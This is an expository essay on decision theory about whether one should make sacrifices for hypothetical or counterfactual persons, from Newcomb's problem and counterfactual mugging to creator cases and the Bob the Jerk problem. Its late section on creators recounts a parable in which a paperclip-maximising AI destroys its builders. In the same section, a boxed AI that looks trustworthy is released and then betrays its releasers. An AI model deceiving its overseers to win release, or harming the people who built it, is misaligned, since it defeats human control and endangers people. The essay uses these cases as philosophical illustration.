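# Whether to Trade with Hypothetical or Counterfactual Persons

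## Trades without contact, and decisions judged before the evidence

Trade with hypothetical or counterfactual persons is a problem in decision theory and the philosophy of existence. The question is whether you should make a sacrifice to do a favour for someone who does not exist, on the grounds that they would have done the same for you. It arises because some theories of rational choice imply that you should give something up for benefits you would have received only if events had gone differently. The usual examples involve a single chooser and some boxes of money. Applying the same reasoning to people who never existed raises this question, which seems much stranger.

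A hypothetical person is someone you describe or imagine without assuming that they exist anywhere, such as a lighthouse keeper called Marta whom you have just made up. A counterfactual person is someone who would have existed, or would have been in a different position, if some definite event had gone differently. If your parents tossed a coin to decide whether to have a child that year or wait, and they had you that year, the child they would have had after waiting is a counterfactual person. So is the version of you who caught the train you missed this morning. The difference matters for trading because a definite event comes with a probability and some account of what the absent person would have done, while nobody has fixed either for Marta.

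### What the theories hold fixed

Nearly everyone in this debate starts from expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, list the outcomes it might have, multiply the value of each by its probability if you act that way, and add up. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

where a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, x is whatever you have observed so far, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and the hooked arrow stands for "if I did a, then o". Rival theorists accept the sum and fight over the arrow. Some of them also fight over the x, and that second quarrel matters more for people who might have existed.

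Your prior is the set of probabilities you hold before taking any evidence into account, and updating means replacing it with probabilities that fit what you have learned. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first. If you draw a red ball without replacing it, the chance that the next one is red falls to 4/9. A policy is a rule that fixes what you do in every situation you might meet, such as "bet on white after a red ball and on red after a white one". On the ordinary view, you update first and then choose an act. The alternative is to choose a whole policy using your prior, then follow it in whatever situation you meet.

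Newcomb's problem is the standard test for the arrow. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. Omega, also called the Predictor, forecasts people's choices and is right 99% of the time. It sets two boxes in front of you and leaves. You can see $1,000 in box A. Box B is closed, and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Do you take both boxes, or only B?

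An evidential decision theorist treats each possible act as evidence, holding fixed only what she has already observed and updating everything else. Leaving box A is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist holds fixed everything that his act does not physically cause, including the contents of box B. Taking both then comes out $1,000 ahead whatever probability he gives to the million, so he takes both and usually gets $1,000.

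Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory, under which you choose the output of your decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, holding fixed everything that doesn't depend on that output. Omega's forecast does depend on it, because Omega worked out what that procedure would produce. A functional theorist therefore lets the forecast vary with her choice and leaves box A behind. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

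The functional theorist agrees with the evidential theorist on Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when an act and an outcome are merely correlated. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before fifty, compared with 10% of people who do not. A second study traces this to a gene whose carriers tend both to chew gum and to get abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die and 99% of abstainers do, so the gum helps. But chewing is also evidence that you carry the gene, so by the evidential rule, taken at face value, you should abstain (some of its defenders deny this). Causal and functional theorists both chew, because the gene is not a prediction of anyone's choice and they therefore hold it fixed when they compare the options.

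Updateless choice changes the x. You choose the policy that is best by the prior and follow it even after learning which situation is actual. The policy can still take account of what you see. In Dai's urn, the policy that scores best over all the orders in which the balls might come out has you announce 4/9 after a red ball, exactly as if you had updated. Updating and updateless choice recommend different acts only where someone's treatment of you in one situation depends on what you would do in another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a rule instead of a single act is not enough to make you act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act; you also have to stop conditioning on your observations. Functional decision theory as first defined combines this updatelessness with its own notion of what depends on your choice,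 and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

### When the money is already in view

In another version of the problem, box B is transparent. Omega fills B if it predicts that you would leave box A behind after seeing that both boxes are full. You see a million dollars in B and a thousand in A.

The causal theorist takes both boxes, as before. This time the evidential theorist does too, because she has already seen that the box is full, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The functional theorist leaves the $1,000 in box A. If you evaluate the options as policies, before anyone has looked, leaving box A is worth about $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, given the same 99% accuracy. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on the proposal, grants that people who take one box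 mostly end up richer, but still holds that taking both is rational because, with both boxes in view, it guarantees you $1,000 more.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if you agree to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine once you arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell when people lie with 99% accuracy, and being left to die would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, causal and evidential decision theorists both see nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance, so she leaves them in the desert. If her 1% error rate applies to honest and dishonest travellers alike, the policy of paying has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for the policy of keeping the money.

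Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as inconsistent and suspect that moral overtones partly explain it, since cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. The same suspicion is reasonable in any case about favours, because people can easily mistake gratitude for prudence.

In both of these cases, the person who pays is usually better off because she is the kind of person who pays. She is alive in the city, or she has a million dollars in front of her. In counterfactual mugging, the person who pays gets no such benefit.

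### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you it fell tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin fallen heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what you would have done. You had not heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have committed to paying, and you will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so you cannot rely much on parallel branches of the universe where it fell heads.

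Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, because no money moves on either face. Once you know that the coin fell tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing at all. Comparing policies is no help if you have already updated. With all your probability on tails, the policy of paying is worth −$100 and the policy of refusing $0. To get the $4,950 you must keep half your weight on a heads that you know did not happen.

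Dai shows how to do this by writing the case as a small program (with heads and tails swapped). You start with $100, and the program runs once for each face of the coin. Omega asks you for money in one run and forecasts your answer in the other, so both runs use your decision procedure. Each run keeps its weight of one half, whatever you have seen. A payer finishes with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. A refuser finishes with $100 in both, so the payer again comes out $4,950 ahead on average.

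If Omega forecasts correctly with probability q, whether your policy is to pay or to refuse, then the expected gain from paying rather than refusing is $5,000 × (2q − 1) − $50. This is positive whenever q is above 0.505, so Omega only needs to forecast slightly better than chance.

Choosing the prior is much trickier. A reader of Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before meeting either of them, you assigned probability p to No-mega and 1 − p to Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing $10,000 × p, so refusing is the better policy once p passes about one third. You could reply that you have now met Omega and that No-mega almost certainly doesn't exist, but this uses evidence of the kind that, as another reader objected, the updateless approach was supposed to set aside. An updateless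 chooser therefore has to explain which prior she is using and why it includes some possibilities and not others.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but doesn't need a superhuman forecaster. Alice holds a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to an opponent. The surer the opponent is that the card is high, the more she loses, up to a dollar. With a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, the opponent can infer that any card she hides is high. That habit costs her 50 cents a game on average, while never showing costs her 25. So when Alice hides a low card, she takes a loss for the sake of a version of herself with a high card, who does not exist in that game. *Embedded Agency* describes updateless choice as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to, but adds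 that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the possible situations. This condition will matter for deals that nobody existed early enough to make.

### Exchange with someone you cannot reach

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses the simplest example, a prisoner's dilemma between two identical players. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. A causal decision theorist calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so he defects, and so does his copy. Soares and Fallenstein object that the two cannot choose differently,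 so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. Cooperating can also be better when the players are not exact copies. Against an opponent who matches your choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

The two players are linked by dependence, meaning that one would have acted differently if the other's policy had been different. Trade without contact needs this kind of link. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a closely related idea with two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but they compute the same function, so one could not have given a different answer unless the other had too. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

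Everyday examples often leave it unclear whether one person's choice depends on what the other would do. One reader of Nesov's post described a lottery with two $100 tickets left, one of them the $10,000 winner. While you are out, a neighbour buys a ticket on your behalf, picks the loser, and asks for his money back. Another reader thought that you owe him the $100. A third asked whether he would have handed over the winnings *only if* you were someone who would have repaid him for a losing ticket. If he would have handed them over regardless, you may still owe him the money, but not because his choice depended on whether you would repay him.

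Counterfactual trade is acausal trade with a partner from a way things could have gone but did not. The online discussion *counterfactual trade* includes the familiar example of helping a friend in trouble, with no hope of repayment, because the friend would have done the same. A critic there answers that the friend is real, and that help without hope of repayment is altruism, not trade. Both points seem right to me about this example, but neither applies to cases like Nesov's, where the partner is not real and the terms are exact.

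Counterfactual mugging fits the definition, except that your trading partner is another version of you. The you who sees tails gives up $100, and the you who would have seen heads receives $10,000 only if Omega predicts that you would pay on tails. The two cannot communicate, since only one of them ever becomes actual. The trade is lopsided because the you who sees heads never has to do anything in return. The you who sees tails can justify paying only by appealing to a bargain that both would have welcomed before the toss. In Nesov's version, the payment benefits only the counterfactual you. Suppose instead that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and also gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases gains $9,900 however the coin lands, so she is enriching herself, as in Newcomb's problem.

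The person in the other outcome is still you, because you exist whichever way the coin falls. The two versions of you share every memory up to the toss and want much the same things. Before the toss, you were a single person who could have agreed to the bargain for both versions, had you known of it, and you would have expected to gain from it. None of this is true when the coin decides who exists, as it does when you are asked to create someone who would have created you.

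## Whether you owe anything to whoever chose to create you

Suppose for now that your creator is real and you already exist, so the only open question is whether to do what he made you to do. HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets up this case with two boxes that hold $100 each. You may take both boxes or only box B, and the choice has no other consequences. Before you choose, Omega tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos. He predicted how each embryo would choose between these options as an adult, and he created only those he expected to take just box B. His predictions were very accurate, though not perfect.

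Taking one box costs you $100 and seems to gain you nothing. The prize is your own existence, and you can be at least as sure of that as of a million dollars in a transparent box. You won't fade away if you take both boxes, and nothing in the story suggests that Prometheus will punish you. If he expected you to take only one, he made a mistake. Many readers of the essay therefore took both boxes without hesitation.

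The answer changes if you compare policies in advance. Let a be the probability that Prometheus judges a blueprint correctly, whichever kind it is. Let V be the value of your life to you if you ignore his demand, with never existing counted as zero (some philosophers deny that the two can be compared at all). Let C be the cost of complying. If your policy is to comply, he makes you with probability a, and you get a life worth V − C. If your policy is to refuse, he makes you only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, and you get a life worth V. Complying is the better policy when

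a(V − C) > (1 − a)V, which is to say when C < V(2a − 1)/a.

At a = 0.9, the limit is about 0.89V, so it would be worth giving up almost nine tenths of the value of your life. At a = 0.6, the limit is a third of V, and at a = 0.5, when Prometheus is guessing at random, it is zero. If C is $100 and you value existing at $1,000,000, complying is the better choice once a is above 0.500025.

An agent who is certain that she exists compares V − C with V, so complying only makes her worse off. Causal and evidential decision theorists both make this comparison, as they do with transparent boxes, so they take both boxes and leave with $200. A functional decision theorist takes one box if Prometheus's guess depended on what she would decide. Unlike someone who pays Omega after the coin lands tails, she usually benefits from her policy, because most of the people who have it are created.

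One reader tried to justify taking both boxes by updateless reasoning. The reader added up the winnings of every version of you that faces the choice, reasoning that each gets $200 by taking both boxes and $100 by taking one, and that nothing you do affects the versions that never existed. But your policy also determines how many versions get to face the choice. The same reader soon noticed that adding up winnings this way seemed to recommend taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem too. Another reader put the disagreement in terms of population ethics, saying that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should take one box, and someone who wants the highest average should take both.

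### How much to give up

Aris Katsaris, one of the most persistent critics in the discussion of the essay, kept Prometheus but changed the options to horrible self-mutilation (A) and a million dollars (B). Prometheus creates only the people he expects to choose A, and his predictions are right 99.99% of the time. By the formula, you should accept any loss smaller than about 99.99% of V. Many people would rather live with a terrible injury than never have lived, so their best policy is to mutilate themselves and leave the money.

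Katsaris takes the million. He grants that for every person like him there will be about 10,000 who mutilate themselves, but he already knows which kind he is, and he is the one he cares about. He therefore considers the probability that Aris Katsaris will take the money, which is close to 1, rather than the probability that a person made by Prometheus will. In the inequality, he gives all the weight to the situation in which he exists, so C is only a loss to him whatever the value of a. Someone who complies still weighs C against the chance of never having lived. The two sides disagree in the same way when only $100 is at stake, though it hardly matters who is right in that case.

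His objection also applies to anyone who leaves $1,000 behind in transparent boxes, because they too can see what the predictor did. Katsaris accepted this and called the transparent version stupid as well. He complained that to win the million, you have to be willing to take box B even when you can see that it is empty. Someone pointed out to him that this complaint doesn't apply to Prometheus, because the people Prometheus rejects never exist to see anything. Katsaris later read Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory and changed his mind about the transparent boxes, because agents who take one box find it full more often. He doubted that he could do it himself, though, and he did not change his mind about the mutilation.

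Soares, in *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, answers people who say they are already certain of the outcome. He splits every problem with a fallible predictor into one case where the prediction was right and one where it was wrong. The rival theories agree about what to do if it was wrong, and about how to combine the cases, so they can only disagree about the case where it was right. In that case, Soares argues, you can't refuse and still be in that situation. He compares it to being offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that you are going to choose the bonk. Reaching for the cookie contradicts the description of the problem, so you have to ask what happens to people who contradict it instead of assuming that you would get a cookie.

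Those people die in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker, Soares's main example, and never come to exist in the Prometheus case. If Prometheus was right about you, complying gives you V − C and refusing gives you nothing. If he was wrong, complying gives you nothing and refusing gives you V. Weighting the two cases by a and 1 − a gives the inequality above.

Soares addressed his notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who could imagine an objector replying that this is simply wrong as metaphysics. Soares agreed that this objection, unlike the charge that he passes up guaranteed money, would be a valid argument against his actual position. The metaphysics is also harder to accept here than in the hitchhiker's case. The hitchhiker only has to imagine being somewhere else, but you have to look at two boxes and conclude that if you took both, you would never have existed.

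### What Prometheus would have to know

Some readers saw the appeal of taking one box only when they imagined Prometheus running a conscious simulation of each candidate. In that case you might be the simulation, and taking both boxes might stop him from creating the physical you. Even a causal theorist then has a reason to take one box if she cares whether that person lives, because her choice would affect what Prometheus does next. But this changes the problem, since she no longer knows that he has finished deciding. In the original story, he guessed your choice from a blueprint and has already created you.

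A predictor may not need to simulate the whole person. Soares imagines a being who can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you would take one box. She only has to work out what your decision procedure yields in one simple problem. If Prometheus can do this from a blueprint, his choice depends on yours in the sense that matters to a functional decision theorist.

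Prometheus could also have predicted accurately without working out how you decide. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses a predictor who forecasts by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Her record may be good, but her forecast for you would have been the same whatever your decision procedure produced, so a functional decision theorist takes both boxes. According to the reply, it makes no difference whether an intelligent agent or a blind physical process does the sorting. So if Prometheus only looked for a gene that is common among people who take one box, he could be right about 90% of embryos and you would still have no reason to do the same.

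### Evolution as a creator

The second half of HonoreDB's essay replaces Prometheus with natural selection, named Azathoth after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People say that a knife has a handle so that you can hold it without cutting yourself, and that you have eyebrows to keep sweat out of your eyes. Strictly speaking, both came from a process that favoured useful designs, not from their later use. But a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem already says that box B contains a million *because* she is going to leave box A. HonoreDB argues that she should take the other explanations just as literally, and conclude that she exists because she is going to have lots of children.

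If so, she should make sacrifices to leave more descendants, or else accept a lower chance of having existed. In some situations the way to leave more descendants is to cheat, rape or murder. HonoreDB finds this repugnant and begs readers to refute the argument.

Several people replied that evolution involves no prediction of what you will do. You exist because your ancestors reproduced, and plenty of people exist who never have children. HonoreDB answered that something can work as a predictor without being designed as one. Suppose Omega makes no forecasts, but finds the past player who most resembles you and fills your box if that player took one box. Taking one box still seems best. Your parents might be like that past player.

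Another reader worked through this with numbers. Suppose there is a 95% chance that you will make the same choice as the player most similar to you. With the usual prizes, taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000, the same as with a forecaster who is right 95% of the time. Now suppose the similar players are your parents, and taking one box stands for having children. Since you exist, you know they took one box, so your million is there whatever you do. Most people will follow their parents, and the 5% who don't will get an extra $1,000.

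This can't be the whole answer, because when the boxes are transparent you also know what the predictor did. A reader imagined a better example, in which a God predicts that everyone in the world will leave box A, and so puts a million dollars in everyone's box B. Box A contains a white elephant that most people would pay to avoid, but you value it at $1,000. God is right about nearly everybody, but he would have filled your box whatever you were like, so you lose nothing by taking the elephant as well.

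The inequality needs a small change to handle cases like this. Let r be the probability that you come to exist if your policy is to comply, and s the probability if your policy is to refuse. Complying is better when r(V − C) is greater than sV, or in other words when

C < V(1 − s/r).

For Prometheus, r = a and s = 1 − a, which gives the earlier formula. If a creator would have made you either way, r equals s, the limit is zero, and any sacrifice is a waste, however often his predictions about people are right. Evolution looks like a creator of this kind. Your parents would still have met and had you even if you were someone who would read an essay about decision theory and decide against having children.

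### The smoking lesion

One of HonoreDB's critics compared the argument to the smoking lesion, a well-known problem with the same structure as the one about chewing gum and throat abscesses. In it, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but some people have a lesion that both causes cancer and inclines them to smoke, and abstaining doesn't remove the lesion.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws the smoking lesion problem as a causal diagram in which your decision procedure influences only your action. In any diagram of that form, functional decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory, which here is to smoke. In the critic's comparison, smoking corresponds to acting morally in defiance of your evolved drives, and the lesion corresponds to genes that incline people to act that way, which made your birth less likely. A theory that recommends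 both taking one box from Omega and smoking can therefore allow you to act morally.

Another participant replied that the lesion only produces an urge, and that once you have felt the urge, nothing you choose can affect your genes. Reproduction seemed different, since whether you pass on your genes depends on what you finally decide. A sceptic answered that this is true of passing genes on to your children, but your own existence depended on whether your ancestors passed theirs on to you. Someone then defended the argument by imagining a gene that affects how people decide whether to have children. If it led people to stay childless, your ancestors would have stayed childless too, and you would not exist. But this links you to your ancestors only if the gene made them reason about the question as you do, and presumably none of them considered whether they were trading with evolution.

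There could be creatures whose ancestors worked through the same argument they do. One reader described a planet where conditions stay almost exactly the same for a vast number of generations and no generation can leave messages for the next. The inhabitants could all work through the argument from scratch. If you lived there, your conclusion would also be your ancestors' conclusion, and you would have good reason to pay attention to it.

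### Parents with expectations

Parents, unlike evolution, can have expectations about their children. Katsaris imagined a mother who had you because she was 99.9% certain that you would support the Boston Celtics, and parents who had you because they were equally certain that you would become a jihadist. He thought it insane to say that you must therefore support a team you hate or fight for a religion you don't believe in, and called this an imaginary debt to your ancestors. HonoreDB preferred these examples to evolution, and was sure that many real parents had good reason to be confident about how their child would turn out and would not have had the child otherwise.

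If the mother could pick out future Celtics fans as reliably as Prometheus picks out people who take one box, the limit would be about 99.9% of V, and cheering for a basketball team is a far smaller sacrifice than that. Killing people could exceed the limit. Another reader pointed out that some demands are so horrible that it would be better not to exist than to obey them, which means that C is greater than V. If you care about the victims, C has to include what happens to them.

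But the mother probably got her 99.9% from knowing what children in Boston are usually like. She could be right about nearly all of them without being able to distinguish you from a child who would grow up to hate basketball. Her expectation explains why she wanted a child, but you would have been that child whether or not you grew up to like basketball. She may still deserve your gratitude, as people do when they benefit you without asking for anything, but she did not have you in exchange for your support.

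For real parents, r and s may not be exactly equal, since parents know how they themselves think and their children may come to think the same way. If a child who would refuse were 99.9% as likely to be born as one who would comply, the formula would justify a sacrifice of up to a thousandth of V, or about a month of an eighty-year life. One defender of updateless choice in the same discussion guessed that such links between ordinary people are weak, but admitted not knowing how to calculate them. It also isn't obvious that the links would favor compliant children, since some parents would be more eager to have a child who ignored their wishes.

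### A father who follows the same theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes a case with a much stronger link between parent and child. In Procreation, from his *On Functional Decision Theory*, you are wondering whether to have children, and you know that they would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. You would rather have a miserable life than no life. If the theory had ruled out having children, your father would probably have had none, and you would not exist. Under the theory, you should therefore have children, and you end up miserable. A causal decision theorist with the same kind of father has no children and a much better life.

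Schwarz objects that functional decision theory requires you to consider what would happen if it advised all its followers differently, even though you are choosing only for yourself. These followers need not be related. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently adopt the same decision theory. In Procreation, suppose that with probability q your father's choice depended on the same advice as yours, and that otherwise he would have had you anyway. Then r = 1 and s = 1 − q, so the theory recommends having children whenever the misery would lower your utility by less than qV.

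Some defenders of functional decision theory say the comparison is unfair. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, argues that because the father follows the theory by stipulation, people in the case fare worse for following it, not for the decisions they make. A commenter on Schwarz's essay made a similar point in 2022, saying that the causal theorist chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the functional theorist chooses between a bad life and none. Heighn also describes a mirror image of the case, in which your father followed causal decision theory. There, he claims, functional theorists live happily without children and causal theorists don't exist. This can't be right as it stands, because a father who followed causal decision theory in that situation would have had no children, whichever theory they would have followed.

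Heighn has a better version in which your father followed the same theory as you, whichever that is. Functional theorists then have miserable lives, while causal theorists are never born. This version treats both theories equally, and before anyone is born the functional theorist has the better prospects. But it won't persuade someone who starts from the fact that she exists. If a causal theorist did exist in this situation, perhaps because her father made a mistake, she would still be better off without children. Heighn's opponent in the debate, who writes as omnizoid, said that functional theorists could do better in the original case by following causal decision theory. Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that this was not an option, because the only question was whether to have children.

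Others have argued that the case is impossible. Your father would have had this reason to have you only if his own existence had depended on his father's choice in the same way, and so on back through the generations. An ancestor at the start of the line would have had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz replies to a later version of this objection that he only said you have *reason to believe* that your father faced the same choice. This seems enough to make the case possible. The line could have started with someone who was mistaken about his own father, or who had children for some other reason, and you may have no way of knowing how long ago that was.

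Even if Procreation is a good objection to functional decision theory, it doesn't show that you owe your father anything. He gains nothing when you have children, and his decision to have you didn't depend on a prediction that you would. The happy, childless causal theorist in Schwarz's comparison has the same kind of father, and she exists. The functional theorist has children because she can't imagine the theory advising her against it without imagining that it advised her father against it too. Both decisions depend on what the theory advises, but neither person is offering the other anything.

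### Creators who would have made you anyway

HonoreDB noted that the argument about creators, if it worked, would be a marvellous trick for making an artificial intelligence want what its creators intended. Nate Soares tells a parable against relying on this, in which some monkeys build a paperclip maximiser, a machine that cares only about how many paperclips there are. If they build it by accident, it turns them into paperclips to increase the total, rather than cooperating with them by leaving them a few nice things.

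The machine in the parable follows a decision theory that recommends taking only one box from Omega. It would reward the monkeys if doing so led to more paperclips than it could otherwise have expected. But they would have built it whatever it was going to do to them, so it gains nothing by rewarding them. Soares makes the same point with Omega's little sister, Omicron, who puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other without predicting anything. An agent who would take only one box from Omega takes both from Omicron.

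Creating the machine in the hope of a reward doesn't give it a reason to reward its creators if they can't tell whether it will. Soares imagines that people have the machine locked up and are deciding whether to release it. They don't fully understand how it works, but it looks like the sort of agent that keeps bargains. They estimate a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe, decide that a quarter of the universe on average is a good deal, and let it out. They would also have released a treacherous machine that looked the same, so the machine can betray them and get twice as many paperclips without having been any less likely to be released.

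To get something in return, they would have to understand the machine well enough to tell whether it will reciprocate, and keep it locked up if it won't. Similarly, creating someone is part of a trade only if the creator would have withheld existence from a person who wouldn't return the favour. The creator can make mistakes, since the formula only requires s to be far enough below r to outweigh the burden of complying. But he must be disposed to treat the two kinds of person differently, and this is much harder to establish when he is only hypothetical himself.

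## The Bob the Jerk case: creating someone who would have created you

Bob is a creator who doesn't exist. He comes from *The Creating Bob the Jerk problem. Is it a real problem in decision theory?*, an essay by the LessWrong member Ghatanathoah. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, dates it 12 June 2012, the year after the essay about Prometheus.

You have been imagining a man called Bob. You like being alive, but you would like it less if Bob existed. In a world where you had never existed, Bob would create you, but only if you would create him in a world where he had never existed. Omega then gives you a machine that can create Bob. Do you use it?

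Bob is a jerk in this case so that we can ask whether trade alone gives you a reason to create him. If he were good company, you would have a reason to create him whether or not he would have created you. Kindness could also give you such a reason, because he would enjoy being alive. To exclude that reason too, we assume that you care only about how well your own life goes.

Prometheus created you before you chose, whereas Bob has done nothing for you and will never exist unless you make him. Someone who would refuse Prometheus will probably never see the boxes. But someone who would refuse Bob is just as likely as anyone else to be standing next to the machine, because nobody predicted her choice before bringing her into this world. So Soares's argument that you can't refuse and still be in the situation doesn't work against her. She is also better off than the people who comply, since she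 doesn't have to live with Bob.

In this respect, Bob's case is closer to counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. You make the sacrifice in the actual world and benefit only in a world that isn't actual. But the benefit is your existence, as it was with Prometheus, and this makes the case stranger than either of the others. Someone always exists to receive Omega's $10,000, but in Bob's world you don't exist to receive anything until he creates you. The story also doesn't specify a coin toss or any other event that might have gone differently and produced Bob instead of you, so he is only a hypothetical person until someone specifies such an event.

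### What the pact is worth

One reader of the essay tried to work out when you should join Bob's pact. Let Y be the value of your life without Bob and Y − X its value with him, and count never existing as 0. Two sorts of world matter. In the first, you exist without Bob and are able to make him. In the second, Bob exists without you and is able to make you. Your policy gives you the following in each:

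| Your policy | Worlds that start with only you | Worlds that start with only Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Create Bob | Y − X | Y − X |
| Refuse | Y | 0 |

The reader assumed for simplicity that there were equally many worlds of each sort. Someone who refuses then averages Y/2, and someone who creates Bob averages Y − X. The pact is better when Y − X > Y/2, or in other words when

Y > 2X.

So you should join if Bob would spoil less than half the value of your life. If X were zero or negative, Bob would be harmless or pleasant, and you would lose nothing by joining. If X were as large as Y, a life with Bob would be no better than never having lived, so you would have no reason to join.

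Other worlds don't affect the comparison. If you and Bob both exist from the start, you have to put up with him whatever your policy is. If neither of you exists, neither can create the other. And if you exist alone but have no machine, being willing to create Bob doesn't make you worse off.

The assumption of equal numbers matters a great deal, though. Another reader objected that if he lived in a thousand universes and Bob in one, he would be making himself worse off in a thousand universes to gain something in one. To allow for this, let p be the weight of the worlds that start with only you, and q the weight of those that start with only Bob. Refusing is worth pY and creating Bob is worth (p + q)(Y − X), so the pact pays when

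q(Y − X) > pX.

The left side is what you gain in Bob's worlds, where you get a life you would otherwise have missed, and the right side is what you lose in your own. The condition is equivalent to X/Y < q/(p + q), so the fraction of your life's value that Bob destroys must be smaller than his share of the worlds that matter. When the worlds are evenly divided, his share is half, which gives the earlier rule.

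Suppose that Y is 10 and X is 3. At equal weights, refusing is worth 5 on average and creating Bob is worth 7, so you should create him. If p is 1,000 times q, creating Bob gains you 7 in his world but loses you 3 in each of a thousand of your own. Refusing is then worth about 9.99 on average, while creating Bob is still worth 7. With these values of Y and X, the two choices are equally good when p is 7/3 of q. At a thousand to one, you should join the pact only if Bob would reduce your life's value by less than about a thousandth.

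### Meeting the machine late in life

The reader who proposed the rule used Y and X for daily amounts. The reader multiplied each day's value by a discount factor, in case you care less about distant days, and added up the results over your life. If your life would be equally long in both sorts of world and you discount it in the same way, this multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number and makes no difference.

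It does matter if you have already lived for forty years without Bob when Omega leaves the machine, because creating him then would spoil only your remaining years. If he had existed first and created you as a baby, he would have been there all your life. Suppose Y and X are totals for a whole life, and f is the fraction of your life's value still to come when you get the machine. In your own worlds, creating Bob reduces your life's value by fX rather than X, so the pact benefits you when q(Y − X) > pfX. If p and q are equal, this becomes Y > (1 + f)X.

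For example, if Y is 10 and X is 6, you should refuse under the original rule, since creating Bob is worth 4 and refusing is worth 5. But if half your life is over, creating him leaves you with 7 in your own world and 4 in his. That averages 5.5, so you should create him. The older you are when you find the machine, the better the pact looks, provided that Bob would have created you early in life and that he cares only whether you would use the machine when you get it.

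### What Bob gets out of it

Bob must gain something too, or he would have no reason to offer the pact. Let his life be worth Z without you and Z − W with you, and suppose he weighs the worlds as you do. Your worlds are the ones in which he needs someone to create him, so for him the condition is

p(Z − W) > qW.

If you are a thousand times as likely to exist as Bob, the pact is worth joining for you only if he would ruin less than 1/1,001 of your life. It is worth joining for him as long as you would ruin less than 1,000/1,001 of his. The pact makes Bob much more likely to exist, but it only insures you against the small chance that you would not have existed.

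One reader imagined a Bob who isn't really a jerk, just annoying and smelly, and who finds you annoying and smelly too. The reader called this a sort of counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs fit that description if each of you has Y = 10 and X = 3, with equal weights. You both average 7 if each would create the other and 5 if neither would. If Bob would create you unconditionally but you would refuse to create him, you average 8.5 (10 in your own world and 7 in his) and he averages 3.5.

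Creating each other is better than both refusing only when Y is greater than 2X, so the same condition determines whether the case is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is, the most tempting option is to let Bob create you and refuse to create him. Bob's rule prevents this, because he won't create someone who would refuse. You can therefore get only 7, if you create each other, or 5, if you both refuse, much as two identical players in the ordinary dilemma can only both cooperate or both defect.

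### The argument in five premises

The arithmetic doesn't settle whether you should use the machine, because it takes several disputed claims for granted. With those claims written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Bob can be a party to a trade, and whether he would create you depends on whether you would create him.
2. You should choose your policy using a prior that includes worlds where you never exist unless someone like Bob creates you.
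3. In that prior, Bob's worlds have enough weight compared with yours.
4. Being created is a benefit to you, so that a good life in Bob's world is better for you than never existing.
5. The terms leave you with a gain, because what Bob would cost you in your own worlds is less than what you would get in his.

If all five are true, and you care only about your own life, you should create Bob. Rejecting any one of them avoids this conclusion, but each rejection has different consequences elsewhere.

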